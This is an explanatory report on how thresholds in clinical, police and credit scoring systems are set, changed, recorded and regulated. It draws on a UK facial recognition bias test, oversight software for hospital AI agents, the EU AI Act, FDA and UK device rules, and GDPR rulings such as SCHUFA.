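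The silent trial is also valuable because performance becomes harder to measure once staff act on the alerts. If the system flags a child who is about to deteriorate and early treatment prevents it, the record shows an alert with no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. A manager who saw many of these might raise the threshold even though the tool was working. The opposite can happen when a system orders a test automatically and the hospital counts an alert as correct if the patient had the test, since every alert then appears correct. Yan and colleagues describe this as an open research problem.

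PREDICT deals with part of the problem by monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. Every night, it compares the previous month's patient data and scores with those from the model's development. It also tracks how many cases the model detects and how many alerts are correct. The clinical team can set a minimum for either measure, and a result below it prompts a review.

Alert counts give the quickest warning. If a threefold rise took a clinic that reads 100 mammograms a day from 13 daily flags to 39, staff would notice on the first day. They could then look for the cause, which may be an ordinary change of equipment. One of the six Swiss sites replaced its mammography machine during the two years that Blum and colleagues studied.

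Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a five-step procedure for changing a threshold after launch. ClinGuard is software that checks what AI agents propose to do in hospital administration, such as arranging a patient's discharge to a nursing facility. It can approve a proposal, return it for revision, block it or pass it to a person.

1. Start with a cautious default, such as a confidence threshold of 0.9, and treat it as provisional.
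2. Tune it during silent running for each type of task, level of risk and hospital unit. Irreversible actions, such as changes to medication, need a higher value than administrative drafts.
3. Track signs of too many alerts, such as frequent overrides, alongside signs of danger, such as near misses.
4. If overrides exceed a set ceiling, try a new value in silent running.
5. Put the new value into use only after clinicians have reviewed it.

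Local teams can change a threshold only within a declared range, and the software rejects any setting outside it. It also rejects any procedure without a named owner. These checks prevent a busy unit from quietly moving a threshold to an extreme value to reduce its workload.

The fourth step could miss clinicians who have stopped checking, because their override rate would be low and stay within the ceiling, just as it would if the threshold were right. Wu and colleagues have tried the software only on past hospital records, so it is not yet known whether the procedure reduces harm or whether busy clinicians would keep up with the reviews.

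### Who signs

PREDICT lets the clinical team choose the threshold and judge whether the silent trial succeeded. The team members know the most about the patients, but they are reviewing their own choice.

The US Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance, which replaced a 2011 version, recommends that banks name the individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life and subject models to "effective challenge". This is critical review by people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. A junior analyst, for example, may be able to show that a threshold is wrong but have no power to delay the launch. Internal auditors then assess whether the process works, usually without repeating the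 review.

The guidance applies the same principles to products from suppliers, including ready-made parameter values. A supplier may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still validate the product and monitor its results. A bank that followed this advice would need to justify a threshold even if the supplier had set it.

SR 26-2 is weak in other respects. It sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast, and says each bank's own governance should cover them. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis. A rule that flags every cash deposit above a certain sum may therefore fall outside the guidance, even though its threshold determines how many customers come under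 suspicion.

New York's Part 504, a state rule on how banks monitor transactions for money laundering and sanctions breaches, is stricter. Banks must document the thresholds in their monitoring programmes and keep checking that they are still suitable. Every year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the programme complies. This gives a specific person a reason to ask questions before signing, which voluntary guidance cannot guarantee. But the certificate covers the whole programme, so someone could sign it without having looked at any individual threshold. Annual certification is also too infrequent to catch a sudden fault like the one that followed the mammography upgrade.

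In a hospital, the clinical lead could propose a threshold, and a qualified person from outside the team could challenge it. An executive who controls the staffing budget would then sign it off, because the threshold commits the hospital to a certain number of reviews.

### The British police threshold

The police search of custody photographs shows what can happen when an organisation changes a threshold under pressure. The Home Office commissioned tests of the system in the winter of 2023, and the National Physical Laboratory reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody pictures. The database contained the volunteer's own picture in some searches but not in others, where any match would be false.

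| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, all searches | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

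The false-match columns give the share of searches that returned at least one wrong person when there was no correct match to find. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. By age, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

A false match may make a suspect of somebody whose picture is in the database, usually somebody from the same group as the person in the footage. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they were 9% of the top-ranked false matches. White men make up 69% of arrests and were 29% of the false matches. Unlike a real database, the test database held equal numbers from each group, so the true imbalance may be different.

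Some differences between groups remain even at a high threshold. At 0.90, the system made no false matches, but it found the correct picture for 99.0% of Asian men and only 83.0% of Black men. The errors at that setting are missed matches, which may allow an offender to escape but do not put an innocent person under suspicion.

When police chiefs raised the threshold in September 2024, the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The National Police Chiefs' Council reversed the change a month later, citing a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" in documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

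Whether the reversal was reasonable depends on how many of the lost results were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in 100. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the results that forces complained of losing were false matches. But the test pictures were generally good, while police often search with blurred stills from security cameras. The laboratory warns that picture quality can shift the scores and that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit. With poor pictures, many correct matches may have scored below the higher threshold.

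Police could have investigated this by running both thresholds on the same searches for a few months and recording which of the extra matches led to the right person. They could also have tried values in between. In the test, a threshold of 0.85 kept 97.4% of correct matches, and the differences in false matches were no longer statistically significant. Forces could not simply copy that value, because the national database has about 100 times more pictures than the test did, which creates far more chances of a false match.

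The current threshold is secret, but the published results suggest roughly where it is. The Home Office says the system finds the true match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's table, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, and at those thresholds at least 9.9% of searches for Black women produced a false match.

The Home Office published the results in December 2025 and said that the system was more likely to list people from some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". Its main reassurance was that every match goes through two human checks, but the laboratory had not tested whether these checks correct the bias, so its results could not support that reassurance. Police reissued their training, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm that it said could run without significant differences between groups.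 It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at the Metropolitan Police, questioned whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. The APCC said that police had deployed it without adequate safeguards. The data protection regulator, the ICO, asked the Home Office for urgent answers. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported that the two were still in talks in March 2026 and called on all forces to test routinely for bias.

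Council documents stated in November 2025 that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Officers arrested Alvi Choudhury two months later.

The inspectors reported in November 2026, and their findings suggest that the human checks are unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny, they found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators made too few enquiries before acting on a match, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the results. Some users had also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. The Home Office announced that month that it intends to put police facial recognition on a statutory footing. It has also tested the algorithm for a new national matching service and says it will use the results when choosing the service's settings.

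Police forces are more open about the thresholds for live cameras. The Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, and South Wales Police can go below 0.64 only with "a full rationale", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Suffolk Police uses 0.55, but with a different algorithm whose scores are not comparable. An authorised officer there can approve a lower value in exceptional cases, such as a search for suspects just after a terrorist attack. PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* reported in 2025 that the government held no record of each force's settings.

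### What a change record needs

A useful change record lists the owner, the reason, the evidence, the expected errors, the date and the trigger for a review. Suppose a software update halves every score in the invented hospital, so that a patient with a true risk of 10% now scores 5%. The hospital lowers its threshold from 10% to 5% and still flags the same 350 patients.

| Entry | What the hospital writes |
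|---|---|
| Owner | The medical director, by name, with the names of those who proposed and challenged the change |
| Reason | The update halved the scores. The hospital still considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm |
| Evidence | Scores from the old and new versions for the same 10,000 past patients, and an expert review of cases near the cut-off |
| Expected errors | 272 false alarms and 22 missed cases per 10,000 patients, with separate figures for each main patient group |
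| Date | The day the new value took effect, the value it replaced and the software version |
| Review trigger | Fewer than 310 or more than 390 alerts per 10,000 patients, any new software or scanner, or 12 months at most |

The recorded reason matters most to the medical director's successor. Without it, the successor might conclude from the 5% threshold that the hospital now considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm. They might then hire staff for 550 reviews, or "correct" the threshold back to 10%, which would miss half the ill patients. The record also helps to settle whether the hospital has changed the system enough to take on the legal duties of a provider.

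Later staff can compare the results with the expected errors. The range of 310 to 390 alerts is roughly what chance alone would produce around an average of 350, so a count outside it probably means that something has changed. The hospital cannot use missed cases as a quick trigger, because it may not discover them for months or years.

Returning to an old threshold also needs a full record. In the police case, the public knows the reason for the reversal, the month and the two percentages, but not the threshold itself. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many false matches the council accepted in exchange for more leads, or which groups those matches affected.

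A record is also useful only if nobody can secretly change it. In ClinGuard, each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that somebody with privileged access could still delete the latest entries. A copy held by a regulator would make such deletions much harder to hide. If the police council had been obliged to send a copy to the Information Commissioner's Office, the Office would have known about the bias and the reversal more than a year earlier.

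## How AI and product law divides the duties in each jurisdiction

An organisation that changes a threshold may take on new legal duties, which depend on where it is. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all regulate companies that supply medical AI. They differ more over what a hospital may change after buying a system and who has to check the change.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

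The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as credit, employment and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products regulated under product safety law, or safety components of such products, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Many medical devices are in this second group.

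The Act's "high-risk" label is much coarser than the risk categories an organisation needs for setting thresholds. Cancer-detection software and a police face search can both be high-risk, even though they differ in which type of error is worse, so nobody can work out a threshold from the label.

The duties do not apply yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. An October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the missing standards, on quality management, had appeared.

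Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, according to the law firm Cooley. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model after December 2027 and come under the Act if it significantly redesigned the model. It is unclear whether changing the cut-off score could count as a significant design change.

Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk label on the grounds that a professional makes the final decision, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A human reviewer does not change the system's purpose or the area in which people will use it. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot be a reason to exempt them.

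A supplier would not avoid high-risk classification by selling the score and the threshold as separate products either. Under the draft guidelines, systems whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person count as one system. Listed systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment, but Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exception could be narrower than many suppliers expect. The Act also denies the exception to any listed system that profiles people, which rules it out for most tools that score individuals.

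The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not yet final, although comments closed on 23 July 2026. Even a final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Instructions, oversight and the deployer's duties

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires the supplier's instructions to state how accurate the system is, by which measures, and what circumstances could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. They must list any changes to the system that the supplier planned in advance.

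The article does not mention thresholds. A supplier could report only how often an ill patient scores higher than a healthy one, which does not help a hospital choose a threshold. However, the instructions must also include, "where applicable", information that lets the deploying organisation interpret the output and use it appropriately. A hospital could reasonably argue that this requires error rates at several thresholds, but asking for them in the contract would be safer.

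The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. The supplier can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out. For a deferral threshold, the supplier might program the software to send every scan that scores 10% or more to a radiologist, or instruct the hospital to do so. Either way, the supplier has to identify the measure before selling the system.

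Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to override it in individual cases and to stop it, but the article gives them no intermediate power. A doctor who thinks a 10% threshold is too high can refer a patient who scores 8%, if the doctor sees that patient, but has no right under the article to lower the threshold for everyone.

As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, which includes searches for a face in a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. But this requirement does not apply to police and border authorities where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so the people most exposed to a false match may not get this protection.

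The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deploying organisation to follow the supplier's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Omnibus weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but Lewis Silkin notes that the more specific duty in Article 26 remains. A hospital would struggle to show that an overseer had authority if that person needed a manager's permission to stop a faulty system.

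The organisation must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator. Banks and other regulated financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with financial governance rules.

Article 26 has two weaknesses when applied to thresholds. First, it does not explicitly require the deploying organisation to test a threshold on its own cases before using the system. A service could therefore start with a default as unsuitable as the one that would have recalled 48.3% of women in the British mammography test, and discover the problem through monitoring. Second, the minimum period for keeping logs is only six months. A missed cancer can take a year or more to be found, and by then a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted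 the patient's score. However, the article also says that the period must suit the system's purpose, so a screening service should keep its logs for much longer.

Organisations that use systems listed in Annex III to make decisions about people, or to assist with them, must tell those people. This duty does not extend to disclosing the threshold. (Data protection law may separately limit decisions that a system makes alone.)

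### When a changed threshold makes the deployer a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deploying organisation that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that does this could need a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, and the accompanying technical documentation. The original supplier is no longer the provider of the modified system, but it must still give the hospital the necessary documents, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing.

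The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification by two conditions, and a change must meet both.

1. The supplier did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the supplier had it assessed.

*Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is slightly broader. It covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. It excludes changes in a system that keeps learning if the supplier planned and assessed them in advance.

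Suppose the supplier of the invented hospital's tool assessed thresholds from 5% to 20% and put the error rates for that range in its instructions. The hospital currently uses 10%. If it lowers the threshold to 5%, it will flag 200 more patients, 186 of them healthy. The change is large, but it does not meet the first condition because the supplier foresaw it, so the hospital does not become a provider.

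If the hospital moves the threshold to 3%, it meets the first condition, so whether it becomes a provider depends on the second. One argument is that the supplier's accuracy figures and risk assessment do not cover that threshold. Scores that low may be unreliable, and the extra alerts may overwhelm the oversight that the supplier planned. The opposing argument is that the model still gives every patient the same score, so the hospital has changed only how it uses the system. On that view, the hospital may have broken its duty to follow the instructions, but it has not become a provider.

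The first argument seems stronger if the software applies the threshold itself, because changing the threshold then changes the flags it outputs. The second seems stronger if the hospital exports the scores and sorts patients in its own scheduling program. It would be odd for the hospital's duties to depend on which program applies the threshold, since patients would get the same treatment either way.

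*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) treats a similar case as unsettled. A retailer uses the supplier's settings screen to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The settings screen is some evidence that the supplier foresaw adjustments, but a slider from 0 to 100 does not show that anyone tested every value.

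Changing how a threshold is used can matter more than changing its value. Suppose the supplier's instructions require a clinician to read every case, with the threshold setting only the reading order. If the hospital starts closing cases that score below 5% without a clinician reading them, it may have altered the system's intended purpose, because the Act defines "intended purpose" to include the conditions of use in the instructions.

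| Change at the invented hospital | Did the supplier foresee it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 5%, with the same use | Yes | Not a substantial modification |
| From 10% to 3%, with the same use | No | Unsettled, but probably a breach of the instructions |
| Stays at 5%, but cases below it no longer get a reading | No, if the instructions require one | Probably a substantial modification |
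| From 8% to 4%, after an update halves every score | Not by number, although the same patients are flagged | Probably not a substantial modification, but the supplier should confirm the new range |

A threshold can also change without anyone at the hospital adjusting it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one tool estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first tool's supplier recalibrates it, some patients' thresholds will change. Even if the supplier planned the update and nobody has modified the second tool, the second tool may now be using inputs that nobody has validated it on.

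The Commission has left most of these questions open. Its draft guidelines list the ways a deploying organisation can become a provider, but leave the details to separate guidelines on Article 25 that the Commission is preparing. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reposts a Commission notice, also lists guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not count. He also suggests checking periodically whether small changes have added up to a substantial one, which would catch an organisation that moved its threshold by one point every few months.

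Schnurr argues that routine changes should generally stay outside the rules, so that organisations are not afraid to improve their systems. The think tank that published his paper received support or input for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although he states that the views are his own. His concern is reasonable for thresholds. A hospital might keep a supplier's default threshold that it finds unsuitable for its scanner, because correcting it could make the hospital a provider.

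The best time to prevent this is before the purchase. Schnurr points out that the supplier chooses how broad its initial assessment is, which affects who pays for reassessment later. Testing a wide range of thresholds is more work for the supplier, but it lets customers adjust the system safely. A hospital should ask for error rates at every threshold it might plausibly need, and for a documented way to recalibrate the system on local cases.

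### The United States

In the United States, the professional's role can determine whether medical device rules apply. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from its definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must give recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently and not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images is not excluded, even if a health professional signs the report.

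The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. Under the revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. A hospital could then choose the threshold for such a tool without any check by the FDA.

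The reasoning behind this exclusion applies better to patients the software flags than to those it doesn't. A doctor can check the blood results behind an alert and disagree with it, but software that shows only alerts gives the doctor nothing to review for patients below the threshold.

When software is a medical device, the supplier proposes the threshold as part of the product, and the FDA reviews the evidence for most diagnostic AI before it is sold. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs another review, unless the FDA has already authorised it in a predetermined change control plan. In this plan, the supplier describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and their possible effects. For example, a supplier could get permission in advance to set a different threshold for each type of scanner, as long as each threshold passed the agreed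 tests.

This resembles the planned changes that the EU Act allows, but the plan belongs to the supplier and does not by itself entitle a hospital to alter the software. American hospitals have few duties under FDA rules beyond reporting deaths and serious injuries involving devices. Doctors keep their clinical freedom, so a radiologist can recall a woman whose score is below the device's threshold.

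US states regulate medical practice, so Utah could allow an AI agent to renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed with Doctronic, the company that runs the agent, to relax the usual rules for a trial. Doctronic designs the conditions under which the agent hands a request to a doctor, and the state supervises the trial. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the agent handles that class alone.

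A check of that size would expose a common fault but not a rare one. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. The threshold for handing over a case matters most for unusual patients, such as those with a rare drug interaction, and 250 renewals may include none of them. The state would need to keep sampling renewals, with extra checks on the riskiest requests, to find out whether the agent hands over cases often enough.

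### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the supplier of diagnostic software must comply with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. The supplier defines the device's intended purpose and must show that the device is safe and performs as claimed. Much as in the EU, a hospital that modifies a device or uses it for another purpose may take on the duties of a manufacturer.

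The NHS in England adds two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for suppliers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. Both require a hazard log, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician with suitable training. The deploying organisation must revisit this work when it changes the system.

A hospital that moved its threshold from 10% to 5% would therefore need to assess the clinical risk even if the supplier's instructions allowed both values. The assessment should cover the 186 extra false alarms as well as the 14 extra ill patients found. This requirement gives a named clinician a direct part in checking the change, which neither Article 26 nor the FDA's rules explicitly do. But that clinician often works for the hospital that would have to pay for the extra reviews, and the standards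 do not specify how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. They also apply only to health and care, not to police or banks.

### One product in three jurisdictions

Suppose the hypothetical tool reads scans, and its supplier sells it to hospitals in Lyon, Boston and Leeds. The default threshold is 10%, and the supplier has tested and documented values from 5% to 20% in all three places.

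The hospitals could need different settings even if they shared a single legal system.

- In Lyon, an older scanner halves every score. A threshold of 5% there flags patients at the same true risk as 10% elsewhere.
- In Boston, the follow-up test is riskier for the hospital's frail patients. Doctors consider a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, so they want a threshold of 20%.
- In Leeds, the disease is twice as common, but the scores are still well calibrated. The hospital keeps the 10% threshold and flags more patients.

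Leeds is the case people are most likely to get wrong. A more common disease requires more staff, but a patient with a calibrated score of 10% still has a 10% chance of having the disease, so the threshold can stay where it is.

Now suppose Lyon replaces its scanner and a much better treatment becomes available. All three hospitals decide that finding an ill patient is worth 32 false alarms, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 32), or about 3%. Compared with a threshold of 5%, this would flag another 150 of every 10,000 patients, six of them ill. But 3% is outside the documented range, and each hospital has a different way of adopting it.

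| Place | Who may set or alter the threshold | Who must check it | How to reach 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, once the AI Act's duties apply | The supplier sets the range and the hospital chooses within it | The supplier and an outside assessment body before sale; the hospital in use | Ask the supplier to assess 3%, or risk becoming the provider |
| Boston | The supplier, within what the FDA has cleared | The FDA, for the original device and significant changes | The supplier gets a new clearance or uses an authorised change plan |
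| Leeds | The supplier sets the intended use and the hospital chooses within it | The supplier, and the hospital's clinical safety process | Get the supplier's agreement and reassess the clinical risk |

The hospitals might spend months at different thresholds as a result. Radiologists in Boston could use their own clinical judgement to recall patients who score between 3% and 5%, provided the software shows them those scores. Lyon might stay at 5% until the supplier finishes its tests, and the software would fail to flag six ill patients in every 10,000 whom it would have flagged at 3%. That is a real drawback of the legal check, but the check also protects patients, because nobody has shown that the scores are reliable below 5%. If they are unreliable, the hospital might have to flag 1,000 healthy people to find the same six.

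A hospital can check whether its sites' thresholds differ because of the law or because of local conditions by asking if they would still differ under the same law. Lyon's old scanner and Boston's frail patients would still justify different thresholds, but Lyon would no longer need to wait at 5% once the legal restriction ended. The hospital should enter the legal reason in its change record, along with the threshold it would otherwise use.

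## When the law treats the threshold as the decision

EU data protection law already restricts automated decisions, regardless of the AI Act's delayed timetable. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated ..." if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Since a court judgment in 2023, calculating a score can count as such a decision even when a different company makes the final decision. Whether it counts depends largely on how rigidly that company applies its threshold.

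### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such decisions only under one of three exceptions.

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
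- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An automated decision can use health data and other sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

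A bank might hope to avoid all this by having an employee approve each refusal. The 2023 judgment made that harder.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

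In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On its effect, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse loans to consumers with low scores "in almost all cases". It concluded that a scoring company itself makes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

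This reasoning combines SCHUFA's automated scoring with the bank's refusal of OQ. The court justified the combination by pointing to a gap in protection. If scoring were only preparation, OQ could not have demanded the logic behind her score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could not have got it from the bank either, because banks generally do not have it. SCHUFA would also have escaped the rest of Article 22's requirements, although its score had largely settled the outcome.

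The argument is persuasive, but it makes a supplier's legal duties depend on thresholds that its customers choose. Suppose two banks buy the same score for the same applicant. One refuses everyone who scores below 90%, while the other treats the score as one factor among many. The score is an automated decision when the first bank buys it, but probably not when the second does. A scoring company therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores, and has good reason to restrict that use by contract.

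The CJEU set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the CJEU left national courts to decide case by case whether a score played a determining role. In *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the law firm Bristows inferred that a score may fall outside Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on other factors, but it hoped regulators would clarify what "draws strongly" means.

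### How a knock-out threshold affects the deploying organisation

An organisation that uses a knock-out threshold refuses everyone on the wrong side of it, whatever else is in their file. Suppose a bank buys scores that estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and 2,000 of its 10,000 applications a year score below its threshold of 90%. If the bank's policy is to refuse all 2,000, the score determines the outcome once the bank has set the threshold, and the clerk who signs the letters has no say in it.

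The scoring company then needs an exception under Article 22 for producing the score. The bank may need one for the refusal, because a clerk who signs but cannot change the result hardly makes the decision a human one. The CJEU ruled only on the scoring company, so the bank's position depends on what its clerk actually does. PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to stay outside Article 22 to show that the score plays only a supporting role, and to document how much weight they gave it compared with other evidence.

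A bank might also receive a score that the scoring company had no right to produce. PayTechLaw reports that most German legal writers do not think this automatically makes the bank's use of the score unlawful, provided the bank has its own legal basis and treats people fairly. This changes if the bank knows the score was produced illegally or shares responsibility for sending the data. A bank could find it hard to claim it did not know after a regulator has publicly ruled against its supplier.

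The law is less clear when a bank builds its own scoring model. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection when one company produces the score and another uses it, and that gap does not arise when the bank holds both the model and the applicant's file. But the court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many companies are involved, so an applicant could still argue that the low score was the decision.

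Similar reasoning could apply to the invented hospital when it closes low-scoring cases without a doctor reading them, since the effect on an ill patient is serious. The hospital would need explicit consent or a suitable law, because the tool uses health data. It could reply that closing a case takes nothing away from a patient if the tool is an addition to ordinary care. That reply would be much weaker if a doctor used to read every case and the threshold replaced those readings.

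### KSV1870 and the energy supplier

The Austrian data protection authority applied the SCHUFA reasoning in September 2025, after a complaint initiated by the privacy group noyb. A consumer had applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application, then rejected it within about a minute, relying on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen.

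The authority decided that both companies had made automated decisions, but it treated them differently.

| | KSV1870, the scoring company | Unsere Wasserkraft, the energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as the decision | Producing a score that led directly to the rejection | Accepting or rejecting applications automatically |
| Exception | None: no contract with the consumer, no authorising law and no explicit consent | Necessary for entering into a contract |
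| Outcome | A ban on calculating this consumer's score for automated decisions without consent | A reprimand for explaining too little |

The company that rejected the consumer could therefore keep making automatic decisions, but the scoring company could not score this consumer for those decisions. This difference follows from the wording of the exceptions, but an energy supplier's right to decide automatically is of limited use if its scoring company may not produce the score. The ban covers only the person who complained, though other consumers in the same position could make the same argument.

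The energy supplier's exception is also debatable, although the authority accepted it. A person could have checked the application, so automation was arguably convenient rather than necessary.

### Explaining a refusal

The Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 on 30 September 2025 for failing to explain its automatic rejections of credit card applications. When customers asked why they had been rejected, the company sent stock phrases instead of intelligible information about the logic behind the decisions. A company can therefore break the law this way even if one of the exceptions allows it to decide automatically.

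In February 2025 the CJEU set out what an explanation requires, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might meet the requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the secrecy against the person's right to know.

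That kind of explanation is hard to give without the threshold. Suppose an applicant to the invented bank scores 87%, and two more years in the same job would have raised the score to 89%. The applicant doesn't know whether 89% would have been enough. The scoring company knows how the data affect the score, and the bank knows that its threshold is 90%. Unless the two companies cooperate, the applicant may get only part of the explanation from each. The judgment does not oblige companies to publish their thresholds, but a bank that refuses to reveal even how far an applicant fell short will struggle to explain a knock-out refusal.

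### Proof in the German courts

German courts disagree over who has to prove that a score determined the outcome. When PayTechLaw reviewed their rulings about two years after the SCHUFA judgment, people had brought claims only against SCHUFA, not the lenders.

Several regional courts, which hear such claims first, sided with the claimants.

- The Bamberg court inferred a determining role from SCHUFA's sale of scores and from letters by banks, and accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal. It barred SCHUFA from producing and passing on the claimant's score by purely automated means, and awarded €1,000.
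- The Bayreuth court presumed that SCHUFA's scores determine lending decisions unless SCHUFA proves otherwise. It thought it highly unusual for an applicant with a negative SCHUFA result to get credit in automated mass business. It awarded €3,000 for several breaches.
- The Leipzig court required only an abstract risk that the score would be decisive.

SCHUFA said it would appeal all three rulings. Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg have ruled the other way in other cases, dismissing claims that lacked specific proof that the score had determined the individual decision. They point out that the CJEU created no general presumption, and that German lending law requires banks to consider income, assets and other evidence. PayTechLaw adds that it is disputed how far these requirements apply to small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers.

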